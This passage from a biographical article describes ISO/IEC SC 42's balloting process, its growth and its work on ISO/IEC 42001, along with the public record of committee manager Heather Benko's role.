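- to send it on to the enquiry stage, the first vote open to every national body.

If the manager recommends either of the last two and at least two P-members disagree, the draft has to go to a meeting.

ISO's central office, not the committee manager, sends out the enquiry draft for a 12-week vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the P-members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against, not counting abstentions. Countries that vote against it must give technical reasons, and if a reason is not clearly technical, the committee manager has two weeks to contact the country. After the vote, the secretariat prepares a report responding to every comment, and ISO's central office circulates it.

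If the text then needs technical changes, it usually goes to a final six-week vote with the same thresholds. Nobody can make technical changes after that. The committee manager checks the text for errors and reviews it once more before publication.

The dates of these ballots on ISO/IEC 42001 are not on public record. In October 2022, SC 42 approved a form to identify the standard as a "horizontal" project, which other committees have to take into account in their own standards. At its plenary that month, the committee also agreed to hold a ballot on a companion standard for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, just over three years after SC 42 approved the project plan. The companion standard was published as ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025.

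### The growth of the committee

SC 42 had 22 participating and 14 observing members in March 2019. By September 2025 it had 49 and 26, according to the business plan from ISO/IEC JTC 1. A third of the member countries were developing nations. The committee had published 40 documents and was working on 61 projects, 17 of them added in the previous year. More than 800 experts took part in its work, and about 250 people attended each plenary, half of them online.

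SC 42 also works with more than 85 other committees and organisations, known as liaisons, including UNESCO and the European Commission. In 2025 it had six active joint working groups with other committees, on subjects such as health, financial services and the testing of AI. The plan lists 23 outside organisations with the fullest liaison status, and ISO's page listed 25 in June 2026.

This growth must have increased the committee manager's work considerably, since every project has its own drafts, ballots and deadlines. The plan lists "call fatigue" and overlapping meetings as problems. In response, SC 42 surveyed its members and adjusted how it schedules plenaries and calls. Published documents will also require more work from May 2027, when committees will have to track a "stability date" for each one and decide in time whether to keep, revise or withdraw it. The amount of staff time ANSI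 gives to SC 42 is unknown, and Benko also has her nanotechnology post.

Some of the growth took place while the committee could not meet in person. SC 42 had planned to hold its fifth plenary in Paris in April 2020, but because of the COVID-19 pandemic it held that meeting and the next five online, the last ending in November 2022. The online plenaries lasted 10 to 15 days, compared with five for the one in Tokyo. In May 2020, ISO published an article presenting the first online plenary as an example of innovation in standards work. The committee met in person again in Berlin in April 2023, with the option of joining remotely.

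In the same year, SC 42 received ISO's Lawrence D. Eicher Award, which recognises a committee's work. The business plan credits the award to the leadership team, the project teams and the national bodies whose experts write the standards. It defines the leadership team as the chair, the committee manager, the convenors and secretaries of the subgroups, and the editors of the documents. Benko therefore shares the credit with dozens of other people.

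### Documents that name Benko

ISO/IEC JTC 1 named Benko as committee manager of SC 42 in a November 2024 list of officers and again in the 2025 business plan. The 2024 page also lists former officers but no earlier committee manager, so she appears to be the only person who has held the post. Diab acknowledged her in slides from 2019 and 2024, which is evidence that they worked together but not of what she did.

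In 2024, SC 42 was concerned about taking on new projects while still finishing existing ones efficiently and well. In the business plan, ISO/IEC JTC 1 writes that the "CM in collaboration with experienced editors designed training modules for editors". "CM" almost certainly stands for committee manager, and the plan names Benko in that post. This is the best evidence of a specific piece of work she did for SC 42. The plan does not describe the contents of the modules or give the number of editors who used them.

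At its October 2022 plenary, SC 42 approved a business plan "as prepared by the Chair and submitted to the Committee Manager". The wording suggests that Diab wrote the plan and Benko received it for processing. That is a good reason not to attribute the opinions in SC 42's business plans to her, including their optimistic claims about the benefits of AI.

The 2025 plan, which JTC 1 circulated that September, is the latest dated document that names Benko as committee manager. ISO's page from June 2026 shows that ANSI still had the secretariat and Diab was still chair, but it does not make clear who the committee manager was. ANSI still employed Benko in August 2026, and nothing on record suggests that she has left the SC 42 post.

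### The OECD network and her views on AI

Benko's OECD.AI profile, *Heather Benko*, lists her SC 42 post as her main title, so she is probably in the ONE AI expert network to represent the committee's work. The profile does not list when she joined the network, any of its expert groups she belongs to, or anything she has contributed.

The OECD is also one of SC 42's liaison organisations, and it gave a keynote speech at the committee's plenary in spring 2021. It later proposed a project that SC 42 added to its programme. No document links Benko to the speech, the liaison or the project.

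There is no known talk, interview or article by Benko about AI, so her views on AI risk and governance are not on public record. Her 2010 slides cover only nanotechnology.

People other than Benko usually speak for SC 42. Diab wrote an opinion article to accompany the 2023 award. In April 2024, the IEC published interviews with him and the heads of eight national delegations, but not with her.

The current Directives may explain part of her silence. Participants must not comment publicly on what others said in a meeting. Only the meeting's leaders may speak publicly about the consensus it reached, and only as part of an official press activity. A committee manager also has to treat all countries alike, which is a reason to avoid taking sides on disputed questions. But the rules do not forbid her to write or speak about AI in general, and no document explains why she has not done so.
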